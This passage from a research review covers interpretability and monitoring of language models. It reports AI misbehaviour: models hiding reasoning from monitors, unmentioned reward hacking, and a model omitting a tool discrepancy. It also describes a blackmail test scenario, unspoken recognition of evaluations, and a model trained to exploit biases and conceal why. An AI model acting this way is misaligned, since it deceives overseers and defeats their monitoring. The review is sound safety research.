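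Tracing also takes a lot of work. The researchers needed hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. A laboratory that releases several models a year would also have to train a new substitute for each one.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

These methods all assume that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that this assumption was wrong. He helped find the early evidence for superposition and now believes that he and others misread it.

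When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and left its size and training data unchanged. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

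Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis predicts that when a network has too few neurons, single neurons will represent several unrelated features. He instead found that neurons in small networks represent broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might represent many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds. The networks were broadly readable at every size.

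This is a stronger test of superposition than one odd neuron in one network. If the result holds, larger image models contain more to explain, but each neuron is no harder to understand. That is in some tension with the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found newer architectures no easier to interpret than the original GoogLeNet. The two results may not conflict directly, because Zimmermann's participants compared extreme images for units sampled from the networks, while Cammarata judged what neurons do, with special attention to the last layer.

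His figures for language models are more surprising. By his account, raters in *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, and the OpenAI project with GPT-4 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that

- about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
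- about 7% have two related jobs, and
- 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron can mean one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so each sign counts as a separate pole. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one feature learns to detect related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think these features were unrelated.

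The 1.7% and 90% figures use different criteria, so the rise over three years, on much larger models, is not strong evidence against the pace claim. The earlier project measured how well a description predicted activations, while the audits assess whether a neuron's jobs are related. Cammarata himself says the 90% depends on how closely one looks at weak activations and what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

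### Tests of the neuron claim

Other researchers have since tested parts of the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others unused. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in several ways:

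- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test covered strong activations only.
- Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

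The second result is the most impressive because it shows that the descriptions capture something the model uses. The first is easier to achieve, since a rough idea of a neuron's subject is often enough to tell a relevant passage from a random one. The 2.9% is also larger than it sounds. If a model with a loss of 0.9 on OpenAI's test got 2.9% worse, its loss would rise by 0.026, which is more than OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026. This comparison is rough because Qwen's loss was measured on different text.

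Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, through Anthropic's fellowship program. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts. It helps produce the word "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

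In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units for tracing circuits as autoencoder features, and they built a tracing method that uses neurons directly. If this works in large models, researchers would not need to train an autoencoder and would avoid the errors it introduces.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, because compression is needed much more there than in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the model to work. If she is right, researchers can interpret neurons one by one but still have to separate the overlapping features in the residual stream.

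### How many neurons a prediction uses

Readable neurons could still leave large models harder to explain if each prediction uses more of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test kept each model's most strongly activated neurons, set the rest to zero, and found how many it had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. These are the results for models without experts:

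| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose to 286,000 per token, which would mean nearly three million activations for a ten-token sentence.

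The test also raises doubts about the 92.2% of active neurons that Goodfire could remove. Goodfire had left intact a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to each expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

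Explaining one word may require far fewer than 286,000 descriptions. The test preserves everything that affects the prediction, including grammar and style, and a particular decision may depend on far fewer neurons. The test also selects neurons by strength, and a better selection method might need fewer. Still, as in the coverage example, the amount left to explain can grow even while the tools improve. Even if every neuron had a good description, combining the descriptions would take more work in a larger model.

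### From readable neurons to behavior

Critics of Cammarata's essay say this combining is the hard part. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

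Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because Hilton's is about how a model works and Cammarata's is about what its individual neurons do. Someone can know what every transistor in a processor does and still not know why a program crashes. A 2024 essay on Transformer Circuits Thread had already raised the question of how researchers could get from understanding pieces of a very large model to understanding the whole.

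Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026), replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, similarly recalls that the field began partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text has not yet been shown to predict the network's behavior in such situations.

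A case study shows how hard it can be to explain even one realistic failure. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct operating live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a car, it tried to type in a search box that the page did not have.

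A linear probe predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But much of this effect disappeared when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently, so the direction was not a general "imaginary action" feature.

Attempts to find the cause were less successful. Aghzal and colleagues adjusted the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed most responsible, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Existing autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided them. Researchers usually test a circuit by comparing two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "key" and "keys", but two steps on different websites differ in almost everything. The source of a decision also varied. In about half of the valid steps,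 the model had already used the same value, so it could recover the value from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

This model has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The difficulty came from the task, which suggests that explanations can fall behind because models are given longer and messier work, even if their neurons stay readable. Aghzal and colleagues did not use Goodfire's neuron descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether those would fail too.

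Neurons appear to be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models, without the auditor needing to understand the whole model. Examining neurons also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

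### Language models trained to be sparse

Developers can train a model to be easier to interpret instead of trying to untangle it afterward. Some early attempts changed the formula that computes a neuron's activation. One of these, SoLU, is x · softmax(x), which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer are active at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that automatically generated diagrams of what activates each neuron were accurate for the early layers of SoLU models but less accurate for later layers. Few language models use SoLU, so these results are weak evidence about the models people rely on.

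*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a stricter design that lets only the K most active neurons in a layer pass on their values. Its main version, with K = 8, scores 0.866 on an automated measure of how well descriptions fit its neurons, and its circuits are small enough to read. Sparsity makes predictions worse, but the loss follows a regular curve as K and the number of neurons change, and moderately wider layers can make up for even extreme sparsity. Because the neurons already have clear meanings, researchers can use the model to check whether methods such as autoencoders find the right features.

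In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do a simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

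One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quotation. People can follow every step, which is rarely possible with the diagrams from circuit tracing.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Among models of the same size, sparser ones had simpler circuits but made worse predictions, which is the trade-off that DARPA's chart showed. Larger sparse models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the roughly 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

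## Explanations in words: written reasoning and translated activations

Turning neurons, features and circuits into an account of what a model is doing takes expert work. Explanations in words would be easier to use, and researchers can now get them from two sources. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. The other is tools that translate a model's activations into text. In 2026 the chain of thought became a less dependable guide to the newest models, while the translation tools became good enough for Anthropic to use when it checks its own models before release.

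### Planting a hint

Training doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought records how the model reached its answer, even if it reads that way. The model can do part of the reasoning in its activations without writing it down, or write a tidy argument for an answer it reached in another way.

Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
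2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor chose C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Some of these answers would have switched without the hint, because answers vary from run to run. If that accounts for 20 of the 200, and none of those 20 mention the hint, the corrected score is 50/180, or about 28%.

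The best-known results are in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these figures are a historical baseline. They show that a chain of thought can omit something that decided the answer, so a monitor can't rule out a motive just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

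The hint test is harsh, though, because a model needs no intermediate steps to copy a suggested answer. On a long task, it has to keep track of earlier results, and it can do that in the written text. This is one reason *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta helped write the paper.

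### Measuring monitorability

A monitor, often another language model, can catch misbehavior even when a model's chain of thought isn't perfectly faithful. If a model writes that it will delete a file and gives a false reason, the reasoning is unfaithful, but the monitor can still stop the deletion. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it broadly as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include the system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning.

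OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes three kinds of test. In some, researchers change the input, as in the hint test, and see whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to tell how the model solved a problem, or whether its output has a certain property, such as a deliberate flaw. OpenAI combines the monitor's results into one number:

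score = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases correctly passed)

A monitor that catches 80% of flawed outputs and passes 90% of sound ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no sound outputs. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so results are comparable only if the monitor stays the same.

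In these earlier tests, monitors that read the reasoning could do far better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The newest models have been harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

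These comparisons come closer to a proper test of the claim about pace than most evidence about explanation, because each company compared successive models. They support the claim for this kind of explanation, at least over the most recent generations of models.

### Solving problems without writing

One likely reason for the decline is that newer models can do more work without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on this and other trends from the institute's pre-release model tests. In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned that oversight might become harder, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than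 we anticipated."

AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. It rated each problem by how long it would take a student who is good at mathematics competitions. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model had solved would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and a 40-minute problem is not necessarily seven times as hard as a 6-minute one. Still, the change is large and not limited to one company. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the chain of thought.

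The test measures what a model can do without writing, which may be more than it usually does that way. GPT-6 Astra might still write out its steps on most 40-minute problems. But fewer hard problems now require a model to write something down, so a monitor can count on seeing written steps for fewer of them.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) looked for the causes. It found that models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture improved this ability too. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling much faster in 2026 than before, so the ability may grow faster as well. If so, the same improvement that makes models more capable would also make their written reasoning less complete.

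### Controlling what the reasoning shows

Monitorability also depends on whether a model can choose what to leave out of its written reasoning. Researchers test this by telling a model to solve a problem without including certain content in its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at this. It considered the result good news, because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. Among open models, larger ones had somewhat more control over what they wrote, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with longer reasoning.

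By the end of the year, the findings were less encouraging. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, though they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, so this finding conflicts with the one from March. The effect may depend on what the reinforcement learning rewards.

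The trend across generations is also uneven. The forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning in October than any newer model. It came out before the standard test of this ability existed, and for months nobody knew how much control it had.

AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to leave something out, so its results don't show whether models do this unasked. 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures on how common such omissions are in ordinary use. However, there is some evidence that models write differently when they expect to be read. OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI also found that recent models get past monitors that see only their actions more often than earlier models did.

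### When training rewards clean reasoning

Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. Suppose a training process gives a model lower rewards when its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model can then get higher rewards by cheating less or by writing about it less.

In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google measured reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

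If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start the numbers changed as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the hacks the model wrote about would have seen a 10% improvement, although hacking had become more common. Developers can avoid this cause by not basing the reward on the model's written reasoning, but that would not stop models from getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

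Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. They base this on models' ability to reason without writing it down and to control what they write, though they call both imperfect proxies for monitorability. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, and no other method that can fully replace readable reasoning yet.

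### Translating activations into sentences

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool closest in form to a chain of thought, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses and rebuilds activations, but the compressed version is a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

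An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. It works on the activations for one token at one layer, a long list of numbers called h:

1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and computes its own list of numbers, ĥ.
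3. The training procedure measures the rebuilding error, which is the squared distance between h and ĥ.
4. It adjusts the reconstructor's parameters to reduce the error. It trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that led to smaller errors.

The verbalizer has to be trained with reinforcement learning because words are separate choices. A parameter can change by a millionth, but no word is a millionth of the way from "rabbit" to "mouse", so gradient descent can't follow the slope of the error back through the text.

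Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how well activations are rebuilt using the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained variance described earlier. Suppose h has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the average squared error is also 0.08, and the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

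Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen activations where a word should be. The researchers therefore first trained both copies of the model on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training then raised it to 0.6–0.8. These gains were roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

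### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%.

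The NLA for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks, so the descriptions did not become less informative for the more capable model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading this as a trend, because they gave the three NLAs different amounts of training. The tests also don't show that these tasks require an NLA, since an ordinary language model with access to the whole conversation would probably do well on all of them.

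### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A better test is whether the descriptions reveal something researchers didn't already know. Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the five conversations that the researchers analyzed, the descriptions mentioned the language the model later answered in long before it wrote in that language, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the user was really a speaker of that language.

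The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without relying on the descriptions.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different result. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. Circuit tracing, a separate method, supported this. Descriptions of the token where the model gave its answer also referred to deception, but those of earlier tokens did not, so they doubted that the model had planned to deceive.

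The audit also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so in writing, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In one scenario, the model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, and researchers check whether it blackmails the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined in one response and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

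To measure how common this was, the researchers had the NLA describe 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They compared 16 evaluations with records of real use. They flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

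Nobody can check these results directly, because no record exists of what the model internally represented about being tested. The researchers changed conditions that should affect the results. The flagged share rose when they pushed the activations toward "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them the other way. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

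The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often a model recognizes a test. One positive description in 50 is enough to flag a response, so if each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses would be flagged by chance. The sampling can also miss signs that the model recognizes a test. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA flagged it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from that part of the response.

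### Auditing a model with a planted motive

In the most practical test, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a model with a known flaw. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The biases included favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. The agent succeeded if it found the root cause, which was that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them.

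The results depended on what else the agent could use:

- Without access to any training data, agents with an NLA could find the root cause. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible.
- With access to all the training data, agents found it more often if they also had an NLA.
- With access only to the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, agents did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and an NLA did not help.

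Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. NLAs had a different weakness in that they did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviors agents found.

In the second condition, the NLA improved on an agent that already had strong tools, which is the comparison that matters in practice. However, the result comes from a single planted flaw, and the choice of layer made a big difference. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described only particular biases. An auditor who doesn't know the flaw in advance wouldn't know which layer to use.

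### Why accurate rebuilding does not prove a true description

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two models could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the bullet points carries information, and the FVE would then be high even though the English meaning was irrelevant. Something like this happened in early experiments without the training on summaries, when some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

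To look for a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE much, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the meaning of the text. The researchers expect that enough further training could still produce a code.

A simpler reason false statements can survive training is that they can still help identify a passage's subject. Suppose a passage is about Korean royal records and the description names a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The name is wrong, but it still indicates that the subject is Korean history, which helps the reconstructor bring ĥ closer to h. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one. But false claims related to the subject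 also helped, and the differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

The NLAs' descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same as the FVE rose. This is the clearest evidence that better reconstruction doesn't make the descriptions more accurate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods.

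Only claims about the text could be checked, because they could be compared with the text itself. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model's own reasoning. Their error rate is unknown and could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text.

Even a true description may concern information that the model represents but doesn't use. To test for use, the researchers edited descriptions and fed the result back into the model. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", suggesting that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and the carrots to cheese), had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made the added difference large enough, "mouse"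 and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The model therefore seems to have planned its rhyme, but the description captured the plan imperfectly.

### Activation oracles

An NLA's general description may omit the fact an auditor wants. An activation oracle instead answers a question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train oracles on cases where they know the answer, for example because they told the model in its prompt to behave in a certain way. Such cases are hard to find for the questions that matter most, so oracles have to apply what they learned from easy cases to unfamiliar ones.

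Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found two weaknesses. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 points in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked why the model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Such errors are harder to spot than an NLA's because the question suggests what a plausible answer would sound like. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked is better evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian than an oracle that answers "yes" to an auditor's question, since the oracle could be guessing.

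Some of these faults may come from the simple training method, which used a single narrow set of questions. Models that first learned only to reproduce the words just before an activation were often as good a starting point for an oracle as an NLA, and they took less computing power to train.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes less compute and gives single words instead of sentences for the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed table per layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its table produces a list of words, so the lens doesn't need a second language model to write a description.

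The slopes at some tokens are mostly noise, so averaging them with the rest can obscure useful information. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables using learned weights, which mainly discard the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, this lens more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

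The lens has no verbalizer that could make up a quotation or a brand name, but its lists of words need more interpretation from the reader. "Test" and "grader" near the top of a list could mean that the model represents itself as under evaluation, or just that the conversation is about a school exam.

### From audits to routine monitoring

Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The evidence on NLAs supports that judgment. During an audit, a researcher can follow up a suspicious description by searching the training data or running an experiment, so false claims take time to check but need not mislead anyone. A monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to stop an agent has no time for such checks.

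The computation required is another obstacle to using NLAs this way. If each description is close to the limit of 500 tokens, describing every token of a 10,000-token response at just one layer would take almost five million tokens. A monitor can read a sample instead, as the researchers did with their 50 tokens, but it may miss the part that matters. And because an NLA starts from copies of the model it explains, developers have to train a new one for each new model, and larger models need larger NLAs.

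Progress in translating activations is less well measured than the decline in written reasoning. AISI and the AI companies have compared the written reasoning of successive models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLAs improve as they train and that one helped audit a variant of Haiku 3.5, but no one has yet used these tools to run the same auditing test on several generations of models.

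## Forecasts of whether explanation can catch up

No one has yet repeated the same test of explanation over enough generations of models to show the trend, so much of the debate about the future rests on the judgment of people who do or fund this research. Some of them have made forecasts specific enough to check, and two leading laboratories have changed their research plans.

### Amodei's forecast

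The best-known forecast comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in April 2025. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would be very likely to find a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, the weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and its general strengths and flaws. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

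The essay states Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that the full scan would work, even on very advanced AI, within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

He was optimistic because of the previous year's progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits. It had also run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them used interpretability tools effectively.

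But Amodei also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Because they had covered so little, his forecast depended on progress continuing at the same speed. Much of that progress came from sparse autoencoders, which did poorly in practical comparisons published the same year.

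The goal for 2027 now looks hard to meet, since Anthropic does not yet trust its tools for translating activations as a main defense. It is also difficult to test whether a tool finds most of a model's problems, because nobody has a complete list of them. Flaws planted on purpose are the nearest substitute. The bet on 2030 to 2035 is still open.

Amodei thought even partial progress would help, since each advance makes it possible to diagnose more problems. He also proposed using export controls on chips to gain time. If the controls gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because the methods were too immature for lawmakers to know what to require.

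### Google DeepMind's change of plan

On December 1, 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on practical safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped solve them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

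The team was disappointed with its own results and those of others. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but nobody could say what a given amount of error meant for understanding the model. The researchers learned more by testing their prediction that classifiers built on readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. On the whole, those classifiers did not generalize better.

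Smith and colleagues list several remaining obstacles. One is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the disabled part did. Another is that models increasingly work as agents. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens has run its network thousands of times, and each run depends on randomly chosen earlier tokens and on what its tools returned. A complete explanation of a single run would cover only one step of the agent's work.

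The announcement also describes a success in explaining why Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's usual safety tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

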